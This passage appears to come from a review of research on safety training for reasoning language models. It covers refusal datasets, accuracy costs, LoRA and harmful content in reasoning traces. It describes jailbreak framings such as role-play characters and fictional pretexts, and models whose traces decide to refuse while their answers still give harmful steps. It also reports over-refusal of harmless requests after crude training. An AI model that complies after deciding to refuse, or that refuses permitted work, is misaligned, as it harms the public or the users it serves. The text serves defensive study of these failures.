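| DeepSeek distilled Llama 8B | 47.2 | 41.9 to 46.3 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 76.6 to 80.0 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 32B | 73.5 | 73.0 to 75.6 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points across the 20 combinations of a model and a dataset with reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning as largely unaffected. That description fits the two distilled Qwen models but understates the loss for the Llama model, whose accuracy fell with all five datasets, including a 5.3-point drop with one of them. The datasets differ more in their effect on safety than in their effect on accuracy, partly because some traces contain reasoning that goes back and forth on whether to help.

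The learning rate probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments. Zhang and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ on the 7B model and found 5 × 10⁻⁶ best, a tenth of the rate in the Safety Tax experiment. A lower rate gave slightly better accuracy but left the model much less safe. Higher rates increased harmful answers and clearly reduced accuracy.

Two other differences in the training data matter less. Accuracy stayed stable when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000. It also hardly changed when they left out the 100 harmless requests, which one might expect to help the model keep reasoning. However, they ran these tests only on the 7B model, whose accuracy was the hardest to damage in the main experiment.

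### Refusals with an empty trace

The No CoT condition most directly tests what happens when a reasoning model learns to refuse as a chat model does. Each safety example has an empty reasoning trace followed by "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." After this training, none of the four models was both safe and as accurate as before.

The 7B model kept its accuracy, but the training barely changed how often it gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests (62%, compared with 60% before). Qwen3-14B became very safe, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Its AIME score didn't change, and its MATH-500 score fell by less than 2 points. The 32B model instead lost accuracy in math. Its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2% and its AIME score from 71.7% to 52.5%, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly.

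It seems likely that the models learned to close the reasoning trace immediately and sometimes did so on problems that need reasoning. A general loss of ability is less likely, because it would hardly halve a model's programming score and leave its AIME score unchanged. The first explanation is only a guess from the pattern of scores, but a second experiment supports it.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained models on refusals and ordinary helpful responses, then repeated the training with the reasoning traces removed from the refusals only. Removing these traces lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on four reasoning tests from 77.2% to 57.8% and led it to give more harmful answers. The distilled Llama 8B model's average fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts a model's habit of reasoning, though they note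 that the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

To explain why the 7B model stayed harmful, Zhang and colleagues describe how models behave after training on empty traces. If a model immediately recognises a request as harmful, it leaves the trace empty and refuses. Otherwise, it starts reasoning and may give a harmful answer. Refusal then depends on a decision at the very start of the response, as in a chat model. The training examples don't cover what to do once reasoning has begun.

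### Why DirectRefusal worked on harmful requests

DirectRefusal has almost no reasoning either, yet it reduced harmful compliance in s1.1-32B to 0.8%. The two experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain this:

- **Learning rate.** The Safety Tax rate was ten times the one that Zhang and colleagues preferred.
- **Share of the training text.** Each No CoT refusal is only 17 tokens long, while the harmless examples average about 1,430. A thousand refusals therefore make up about 17,000 tokens and a hundred harmless examples about 143,000. If every token counts equally in training, the refusals have only 11% of the weight. In DirectRefusal they have all of it.
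- **Type of request.** Zhang and colleagues trained on disguised requests and tested on plain ones and on other attacks. Huang and colleagues took both their training and their test requests from BeaverTails.
- **The trace itself.** "I should not answer this question!" at least states a decision, which an empty trace does not.

DirectRefusal also works on small models, so model size is not the explanation. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on it at the high learning rate, the share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests rose from 38.3% to 99.5%. Training on only ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share to 89.3%.

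Gentler training has a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues used DirectRefusal with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. They applied it to DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model, the same one that No CoT had failed to make safe. Harmful answers fell from 63.6% to 33.6% on StrongREJECT, but only from 57.0% to 52.3% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and from 53.2% to 50.2% on WildJailbreak.

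DirectRefusal seems to have worked mainly because Huang and colleagues trained so heavily on refusals alone, which would also explain why accuracy fell so far. Part of this safety tax may be over-refusal rather than a loss of reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues compared s1.1-7B's responses to MATH-500 problems before and after DirectRefusal training and found little overlap in wording, which they attribute to the model repeating stock refusals from the training data. If it does so on mathematics problems, it may still be able to solve problems that it declines. This is plausible because the model refused about half of the harmless requests in XSTest after the training and none before.

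### Training on text unlike the model's own

Huang and colleagues had a different explanation for why training on SafeChain lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's reasoning accuracy so little. They suggested that because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, they resembled what the distilled model would have written itself. Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a method called distribution-grounded refinement, in which the model rewrites each trace and answer in its own words before training. In one example, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, the original stays in the dataset.

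The method was tested on s1.1-7B with STAR-1's policy-based examples, DirectRefusal, and R1-ACT, a dataset in which each trace contains a judgment of whether the request is harmful and ends after that judgment if it is. Accuracy is the average of four tests.

| s1.1-7B (%) | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
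| Before safety training | 57.8 | | 38.3 | |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting the reasoning traces recovered 30 of the 39 lost accuracy points with little loss of safety. The rewritten traces can still be a single sentence, so short reasoning alone doesn't cause the drop in accuracy.

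The benefit might come from variety rather than the familiar style. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence 1,000 times, and rewriting each copy separately probably produces many different sentences. STAR-1 already had varied traces, and rewriting them gained only 3.4 points.

Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the model's text drifts from its original style. They measured the drift by comparing the model's solutions to MATH-500 problems before and after safety training. But a model that starts getting problems wrong, or refusing them, will necessarily write different solutions, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause. The measurements are also noisy. Two runs that seem to have used 600 original DirectRefusal examples scored 16.4% and 29.0%.

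The token limit is another concern. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the trace and the answer together, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 30,000 or more. With the 5,000-token limit, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 57.4% for the chat model it came from. Many of the reasoning model's responses may have reached the limit before they were finished. If so, some of the differences in the table could reflect changes in response length.

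### Letting the model write its own refusals

Lee and colleagues go a step further and have the model write the safety data from scratch. Their method, ThinkSafe, works as follows:

1. They put a sentence before each harmful request telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. The model writes a trace and a refusal. It also answers a set of harmless requests, without the added sentence.
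3. A separate safety classifier removes any response that it judges unsafe.
4. The model trains on the remaining responses, paired with the original requests, so that it learns to refuse without the added sentence.

The argument for this uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let *p* be the model before safety training, α the chance that its response to a given request passes the classifier, and *p⁺* the distribution of its own responses that pass. For any other distribution *r* of passing responses,

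$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+}).$$

The first term is the divergence that can't be avoided when only safe responses are allowed. It is 0.69 if half the model's responses to a request count as safe, and 0.01 if 99% do. The second term is the extra divergence from using safe responses from another source, and it is zero only when *r* is the same as *p⁺*. For harmless requests, ThinkSafe's extra divergence is zero. For harmful ones, the added sentence changes which refusals the model tends to write, which adds some divergence, but possibly less than another model's text would. Lee and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

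Across nine Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the method's effect on average reasoning accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.5. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, while its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%.

The best evidence that the source of the text matters comes from Lee and colleagues, who had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model each write a dataset by this method, then trained each model on the other's dataset. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy fell 22.6 points, from 64.9% to about 42%. Copying a weaker reasoner probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because the DeepSeek model itself averages 53.8%. The DeepSeek model also lost accuracy when it trained on data from the stronger Qwen3, and so did larger models from the two families.

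The SafeChain results also fit this explanation. SafeChain lowered accuracy more than DirectRefusal did in five of the six Qwen3 models, but less in all three distilled DeepSeek models, whose style SafeChain shares.

Training on unfamiliar text doesn't always lower accuracy, however. Lee and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable each dataset was for the model before training, where 1 means fully predictable and higher scores mean less predictable. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data scored 1.55 and STAR-1 scored 7.35, but training on STAR-1 left the model's accuracy at 65.0%, about where it started. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, far fewer than the datasets in the exchange, so perhaps only a large amount of unfamiliar text lowers accuracy substantially. Familiar text can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B lost 19 points after training on its own refusals without traces.

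### The same refusals with a smaller change to the weights

If the text were the whole cause, DirectRefusal would be costly however a developer trained on it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that it isn't. They trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models on DirectRefusal, once with all the weights free to change and once with LoRA. LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with

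$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where *W* stays fixed, training adjusts only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and α is a scaling constant. The rank *r* limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can move. With full training, the models became safer but lost accuracy in mathematics, science and code. With LoRA they became about as safe and stayed close to their original accuracy, even at a rank of 1. Full training had spread its changes over many more directions, effectively about 40 to 100 in most layers of the 14B model.

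Lee and colleagues used LoRA for all their comparisons, which gives a larger sample. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points across their nine models, and by 4.7 points at worst. In the Safety Tax experiment, accuracy fell by 30.9 points. Its data came from the same recipe, so most of that loss must come from how the training changed the weights.

Mixing the safety data with reasoning data also helps, compared with adding it afterwards. Yong and Bach mixed in 50 STAR-1 examples and saw no fall on MATH-500. Xie and colleagues trained the finished s1.1-7B on STAR-1 alone, and its score on the same test fell from 81.4% to 54.3%. They also used 1,000 examples rather than 50, so the order of training isn't the only difference. Still, we would expect this contrast if a model loses reasoning ability when it trains on refusals alone.

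### How the cost compares with that in chat models

Chat models usually lose little accuracy from safety training. Tulu 3, for example, lost about one point in mathematics. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) reports changes of about 0.2 points or less on three general tests after safety training. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), DPO on safety data left accuracy on closed-ended questions unchanged. One model scored much lower on open-ended questions, but the score measured word overlap with a reference answer, which also falls when a model changes its style or refuses more often.

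Reasoning models can keep about as much of their accuracy as chat models do after refusal training. Their average loss of 0.8 points with the datasets from Zhang and colleagues, which include reasoning traces, is close to the Tulu 3 figures. When the training is crude, reasoning models can lose more accuracy than chat models, though this difference is less certain than it looks.

Many studies of chat models use tests that need little reasoning, and these can miss most of the damage to reasoning accuracy. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trained an adapter on a reward for being helpful, honest and harmless, and then varied its strength. When the strength rose from 0 to 2, the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 82.2% to 65.5% on the math test GSM8K. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 2 points. The GSM8K drop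 is not a typical result of refusal training, because the reward covered more than refusal and Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.3 points on the same test.

Second, the training methods differ. Tulu 3's developers mixed safety examples into a broad training set, while Huang and colleagues trained on refusals alone. Huang and colleagues did not also train the original Qwen chat model on refusals, which would have shown directly whether reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to losing accuracy.

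The nearest thing to such a comparison points the other way. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also gave refusal training to a chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and there LoRA no longer preserved the model's other abilities well as it became safer. They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{d}.$$

Here *C* is a constant, Δ is the number of directions LoRA can change beyond those that refusal needs, and *d* is roughly the number of directions the old skill occupies. With one surplus direction, a skill spread over 100 directions loses at most 1% of *C*, while a skill spread over two can lose up to half. They argue that reasoning is spread over more directions than instruction following, so it should survive a small update better. They did not measure *d* for either skill in a real language model. The chat model was also much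 smaller than the reasoning models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and this may explain the result.

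## Overthinking in safety training examples

Zhang and colleagues compared sets of safety examples with reasoning traces and found that they had similar effects on accuracy but very different effects on refusal. They built the first set, Default CoT, in the simplest way, by having DeepSeek-R1 answer harmful requests under its ordinary prompt. They kept the responses labeled safe by ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks both the trace and the final answer. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of these examples lowered average harmful compliance in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model only from 63.3% to 38.0%. In Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 60.0% to 58.0%, a difference of three answers in 150.

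The training worked much better on plain requests than on disguised ones. The 7B model's rate fell from 60% to 20% on 50 plainly worded AdvBench questions, but only from 65% to 47% on adversarially reworded requests based on the same questions.

### Five risky patterns

Zhang and colleagues looked through the DeepSeek-R1 traces and found five patterns that could make a model less safe if it learned from them. OpenAI's o3 then labelled the responses according to written definitions:

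- **Lack of safety awareness.** The trace never recognises that the request is harmful. In one example, a user asked for instructions for stealing goods, presented as a film scene, and the trace dealt only with building suspense.
- **Strong vacillation.** The trace recognises the harm but wavers over whether to provide the harmful content itself. Asked which skyscrapers would be easy to destroy, DeepSeek-R1 called the question dangerous, then wondered whether it was for a story and whether a disclaimer would be enough.
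- **Weak vacillation.** The trace rules out the harmful content but considers going along with the harmless-looking framing around it, such as a character, a scenario or an output format. One user wanted advice on hiring a killer from both an ordinary assistant and a lawless character called Hackerman. The trace decided against real instructions and then planned how to keep both characters convincing.
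- **Harmful additions.** The trace includes details that would help someone carry out the harmful act, even if only as an explanation or a warning.
- **Reasoning–answer inconsistency.** The final answer contradicts the trace. Usually the trace decides to refuse and the answer complies, but an unexplained refusal after a trace that treats the request as acceptable also counts.

Zhang and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean strong vacillation, weak vacillation or harmful additions in a reasoning trace, whatever its length, whereas Xie and colleagues use it for a trace that continues until it reaches the token limit.

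### Why weak vacillation matters

Weak vacillation appeared in 33% of the responses before filtering and in 66% after ReasoningShield had removed the unsafe ones, while most of the other patterns became much rarer. A trace that withholds the instructions and plans some harmless role play is unlikely to be classed as unsafe. A filter that discards half of all responses, but none with weak vacillation, would double the share that show it.

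Zhang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training the 7B model on three sets of 250 examples. Harmful compliance was 45% after training on examples that had only passed the filter. Removing examples with any of the other patterns, but keeping those with weak vacillation, didn't lower the rate. Removing the examples with weak vacillation as well lowered it to 21%.

The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that the other patterns are harmless. All three sets were the same size, so replacing the examples that had other patterns probably raised the share with weak vacillation, which could have cancelled out any benefit from removing them. A set without weak vacillation but with the other patterns left in would have settled this.

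The likely mechanism is that SFT teaches a model to reproduce the whole trace along with the refusal. A model trained on the Hackerman example learns to refuse, but also to accept the role and plan a reply in character. Zhang and colleagues argue that this encourages partial compliance with new requests, which can turn into harmful content. This would also explain the gap between plain and reworded requests, because a plain request has no framing for the model to go along with.

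How a reasoning trace begins can change whether the answer is safe. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models continue from the first 200 words of another model's trace. On its own, the distilled Qwen 7B model gave safe answers to 35.9% of StrongREJECT requests. That fell to 20.8% when it continued from traces by the 1.5B model in the same family, the least safe of the group, and rose to 63.6% when it continued from traces by the 32B model, the safest.

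Other datasets also show that a safe final answer isn't enough to make a good training example. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that two sets of long safety traces, SafeChain and R2D-R1, had limited or negative effects on safety, while STAR-1 improved it. The paper suggests that STAR-1 suits models descended from DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek-R1 wrote it. But a DeepSeek model also wrote SafeChain, so the models' familiarity with the style can't fully explain the difference.

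Selection probably matters too. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to score each trace and answer for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Of 40,961 examples, 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the final 1,000 came from these. The distilled 7B model responded safely to 93.3% of harmful requests after training on these 1,000, compared with 83.9% after training on 1,000 lower-scoring examples and 70.6% after training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples. GPT-4o did not score vacillation specifically, so these results support careful selection in general but not the claim about weak vacillation.

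### Rewriting the examples

Removing every example with a risky pattern would have left Zhang and colleagues with only 6.6% of their data, so they changed the instructions they gave DeepSeek-R1 instead.

They took their first set of instructions from *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which reported that DeepSeek-R1 often identified the risk in a request and complied anyway. When a user asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, the model discussed the legal and ethical problems in its trace and then gave practical advice. Giving it written safety policies didn't reliably help, because its reasoning sometimes placed a request in a less restricted category. The RealSafe instructions tell the model to look for risks as it reasons and to refuse explicitly if they are very apparent.

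Zhang and colleagues then wrote stricter instructions for a dataset they call Improved CoT. Under these instructions, DeepSeek-R1 must not give harmful information anywhere in its response, including the trace. If a request breaks the rules, the model must refuse immediately, without looking for other ways to fulfil the request, even if the user presents it as fiction. To prevent inconsistency, the model must begin its final answer with "Sorry" whenever it concludes in the trace that it should refuse.

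Harmful compliance across the four models averaged 40.8% with Default CoT, 11.5% with RealSafe CoT and 5.7% with Improved CoT. On the harder of the two kinds of adversarially reworded requests, the rates were 63%, 26% and 13%.

Most of the gain therefore came from the RealSafe instructions, which don't mention vacillation. They may still reduce it because they call for a clear refusal, but Zhang and colleagues report the patterns' frequency only for the Default examples. The results show that better instructions produce much better training data, but not how much of the improvement comes from less overthinking.

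Improved CoT doesn't entirely remove the problem either. In one of its sample traces, a user asks how to make a poison and wants the reply to open with a villain's laugh. The trace contains a decision to refuse followed by a plan to start with the laugh, which is weak vacillation by Zhang and colleagues' own definition.

Inconsistency between the reasoning and the answer also persisted in at least one case. When a user asked a model trained on Improved CoT for a plan to steal a valuable artifact, its trace contained a decision to refuse. Its final answer began with an apology but then gave a step-by-step guide.

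### Short and long traces

If extra deliberation can do harm, a model may need very little of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two datasets that GPT-4o wrote. Short CoT has brief traces, while the traces in Template CoT check each request against eight fixed categories, such as graphic violence and privacy. The table compares the results with those for the longer DeepSeek-R1 traces. The rates for reworded requests are averages over two rewording methods.

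| Training examples | Average length (tokens) | Distilled Qwen 7B: plain | Distilled Qwen 7B: reworded | Qwen3-14B: plain | Qwen3-14B: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 | 65 | 4 | 88 |
| Default CoT | 566 | 20 | 47 | 8 | 83 |
| RealSafe CoT | 435 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Improved CoT | 397 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Short CoT | 155 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Template CoT | 176 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

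(Harmful compliance rates in %.)

Short CoT did about as well as Improved CoT in the 7B model and somewhat worse in Qwen3-14B. Template CoT had the lowest average across the four models, at 4.2%. Because training on examples with an empty trace had not made most of the models safe, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs some reasoning to refuse reliably but gains little from long reasoning.

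Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that short and long traces contain the same essential steps, in which the model identifies what the user wants, checks it against a rule and settles on a response. The longer traces add other possible readings, for example that the user is merely curious, but these rarely change the verdict. They also suggest that a short trace leaves less reasoning for an adversarial request to influence.

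The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trace length, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long traces and GPT-4o wrote the short ones, and no model wrote both. Changing the writer had a much larger effect than going from Improved to Short. The 7B model's average rate rose from 6.7% to 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the writer of the Improved examples, and from 7.3% to 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the writer of the Short examples.

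The test is also small. The 7B model gave 10 harmful answers out of 150 after training on Improved CoT and 11 after Short CoT, so the experiment can't detect a modest advantage for either. The results show that safety examples of 150 tokens can work about as well as ones of about 400. But 400 tokens is not long for a reasoning model, and the experiment didn't test whether several thousand tokens of careful reasoning would help.

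### Requests that need more thought

A more basic limitation is that models should refuse every request in these safety tests. Refusing a request for a poison recipe doesn't require weighing several interpretations of it. Longer reasoning is more likely to help when the request is ambiguous or the harm isn't obvious.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the second case with a harmful goal that the model had to piece together from fragments. It compared two safety-trained versions of the distilled Qwen 7B model. One was trained on the long traces of STAR-1, and the other with SafePath, which teaches the model to start its trace with a short safety cue. Both were safe every time they only had to retrieve the harmful goal from the text, but they were less reliable when they had to infer it, so long training traces alone don't solve this problem.

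Safety training may often produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't help the model decide how to respond. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined STAR-1, ThinkSafe and two other training methods and found that none consistently led to more meaningful deliberation. The methods mostly traded harmful compliance against over-refusal instead of reducing both.

Kim and Kumar (2026) reach a similar conclusion about current models in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They gave 1,000 harmful requests to four reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The traces mostly stayed safe throughout, and when they became harmful, the final answers tended to become more harmful too. If reasoning seldom changes the outcome, that would explain why shortening it does little damage.

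RL can teach models to use their reasoning better. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model brief SFT on DeepSeek-R1 traces. They didn't require these traces to be fully safe, since the aim was to teach the model to explore. They then trained the model with RL on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests. The reward depended on the safety of the final answer for harmful requests and on its helpfulness for the others.

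They compared this with RL on the same requests without any reasoning, and with further SFT on fixed DeepSeek-R1 traces. RL with reasoning gave the best balance between refusing adversarially reworded requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. RL without reasoning came second and SFT on the traces came last, so the value of reasoning depended on how the model learned it.

The trained model also varied the length of its traces, which averaged 290 tokens for hate speech, usually easy to recognise, and 457 for requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. The answers grew even more between the same two categories, from 165 to 609 tokens, so the longer traces don't prove that the extra reasoning helped. The traces were also about as long as the Improved CoT examples, so the experiment supports using reasoning but doesn't show that longer reasoning is better.

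Peng and colleagues used RL to teach models to recover from the kind of reasoning that Zhang and colleagues removed. For some training prompts, they started the trace with another model's flawed reasoning, which was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model being trained had to continue from there and earned a reward only if it reached a good answer. Compared with ordinary RL, this method raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on adversarially reworded ones, and raised the helpfulness score on harmless requests by 7.8%.

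This is consistent with the finding on weak vacillation. Peng and colleagues updated the model only on the tokens after the flawed opening, so it never learned to write such an opening. In SFT on Default CoT, the model also learns to reproduce the hesitation.

Kim and Kumar went further and rewarded harmful reasoning in the trace, up to a limit, while separately rewarding a safe final answer. They argue that a model has to explore the harmful reading of an ambiguous request before it can tell whether that reading is right. Their model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer harmless requests, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.892 when the reward for harmful requests depended only on the safety of the answer.

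The gain is modest, and it's unclear whether resolving ambiguity produced it. The reward measures how harmful the trace is, not how well it weighs different readings. In one sample trace, the model works through a plan for blackmail and then abruptly switches to refusing. Still, the result shows that harmful reasoning in a trace doesn't have to lead to a harmful answer if training also rewards recovering from it.

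### Refusal examples for chat models

Refusal examples for chat models contain no reasoning between the prompt and the reply, so the model can't learn from them to hesitate before answering. In a role-play example, the reply could still refuse in character, but the model wouldn't learn to debate beforehand whether to play along.

Wang, Tu and colleagues trained three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and three chat models on STAR-1, once with the reasoning traces and once without them. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four sets of harmful requests.

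| Safe responses (%) | Before training | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B chat model | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B chat model | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 8B chat model | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

The reasoning models needed the traces, while the chat models did slightly better without them. On plainly worded requests, the Llama chat model was almost equally safe whether it was trained with or without traces. But on real user conversations, 78.6% of its responses were safe when it was trained with traces and 91.1% without. On adversarially reworded requests, the figures were 87.2% and 99.6%.

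Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar reasoning style disrupts what a chat model has already learned about refusing. Training on traces may instead teach the chat model to reason before it replies, which gives it the same opportunity to rationalize complying. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Training on refusals that give reasons can also help a chat model. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models to answer directly, using 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. The refusals came in three versions: only the statement of refusal, only the explanation, or both. On two sets of direct harmful requests, the Llama and Mistral models complied with at most 6%, whichever version they were trained on. On four harder sets, the Mistral model's compliance rate averaged 27% after training on bare statements, 15% after explanations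 alone and 16% after both. The Llama model's rates were 25%, 20% and 21%.

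## Harmful content in the reasoning trace

A reasoning model can write out harmful help in its trace before refusing the harmful request in its final answer. A chat model without a trace can't fail in this way because its reply is all it writes, so checking the reply covers its entire output.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek's R1 models. A user asked how to infiltrate the United Nations' computer networks. In its trace, the model considered phishing emails and then a route through outside vendors with network access before it noted that the act was illegal and decided against giving harmful information. Its final answer was a one-line refusal.

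In one of the milder cases, a user asked for a way to get reworded articles past plagiarism checkers. The model identified the problem early in its trace, and the rest covered legitimate paraphrasing. A strict judge might still mark the trace as unsafe, although it gives little help with cheating.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) calls a harmful trace followed by a safe answer a "leak", and a harmless-looking trace followed by a harmful answer an "escape". In one escape, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B for "recipes" that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The model planned categories of game items in its trace, then gave instructions for real weapons in its answer.

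### Three measures that can disagree

Latif, Dailey and colleagues define three measures of harmful compliance in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. In each, a language model judges whether a text gives substantive help with the harmful request.

- Answer only: the judge reads the final answer. Responses that never reach a final answer don't count towards the rate.
- Either part: the judge reads the trace and the answer separately, and the response counts as harmful if either one is.
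- Whole output: the judge reads the trace and the answer together and gives one verdict.

If *h* is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a safe one, and *a* is 1 when the response has a final answer, the either-part measure is

$$h^{\rm Any} = \max\{h(\text{trace}),\; a \cdot h(\text{answer})\}.$$

Suppose the judge finds that the trace about the United Nations gives substantive help. The answer-only measure is 0, because the model refused. The either-part measure is max{1, 1 × 0} = 1. The whole-output measure should also be 1, since the judge's instructions count harmful content anywhere in the response, but the judge scores the whole output in a separate reading, so the result can differ. In one test of 1,600 responses, the judge called 41 answers harmful but called the whole outputs containing them safe. Length may explain some of these contradictions, because the judge sees only the first 4,000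 and last 2,000 characters of longer texts.

Unfinished responses also affect the comparison. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, sometimes repeats itself in its trace until it reaches its length limit. In one test, it reached a final answer for only 64% of the 1,200 harmful requests in the AILuminate set. Of the answers it gave, 18.3% were harmful, but the rate falls to 11.7% when measured across all requests. The lower figure isn't evidence that the model is safer, because it didn't refuse the requests it failed to answer.

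Latif and colleagues compared the two measures on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Switching the trace on raised the answer-only rate by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and the either-part rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points. The two measures are identical without a trace, so these figures imply that about 4% to 5% of the responses with a trace had harmful help in the trace but not in the answer.

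Escapes were more common than leaks in all four models. The same calculation implies that in about 6% to 14% of responses, the judge found harm in the answer but not in the trace. Checking only the trace would therefore miss more harmful responses from these models than checking only the answer.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to later models

The first measurements date from early 2025, soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the safety of the traces and answers of R1 and of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from it. Both models' traces were 2 to 14 points less safe than their answers on all four sets of harmful requests.

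| Safe (%) | R1: answers | R1: traces | Distilled Llama 70B: answers | Distilled Llama 70B: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| Adversarially worded requests | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

These averages don't show how often a harmful trace and a safe answer occurred in the same response. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the training set of the same name, counted the combinations for R1 and its distilled versions. It used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the traces and answers.

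| Share of responses (%) | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace, safe answer | 41.1 | 49.0 |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Unsafe trace, unsafe answer | 34.8 | 36.5 |

On StrongREJECT, 35% of the safe answers followed an unsafe trace. The trace was also a good predictor of the answer, since 61% of unsafe traces led to an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of safe traces.

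Later results show a much smaller difference between traces and answers. Li, Hou and colleagues gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini-Pro-3.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5. Two judges scored the severity of every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as preventing physical harm. The traces scored higher on average than the answers in all 15 models, but by at most 0.028 points.

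A gap this small can hide a few serious leaks among thousands of harmless responses. But when Li, Hou and colleagues counted only serious violations, those scoring at least 4, two distilled DeepSeek models' answers were unsafe slightly more often than their traces. On one set of about 2,000 requests, the 1.5B model had 587 unsafe answers and 551 unsafe traces.

The studies' results probably differ partly because they used different standards for judging safety. On most of their tests, Zhou and colleagues counted a text as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the harmful request. A long trace that explores the topic will often fail that standard. Latif and colleagues counted a text as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, and Li, Hou and colleagues only if it contained a serious violation. Checking only the answers misses harmful content in the traces, but traces aren't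 consistently less safe than answers.

### How compliance develops in a trace

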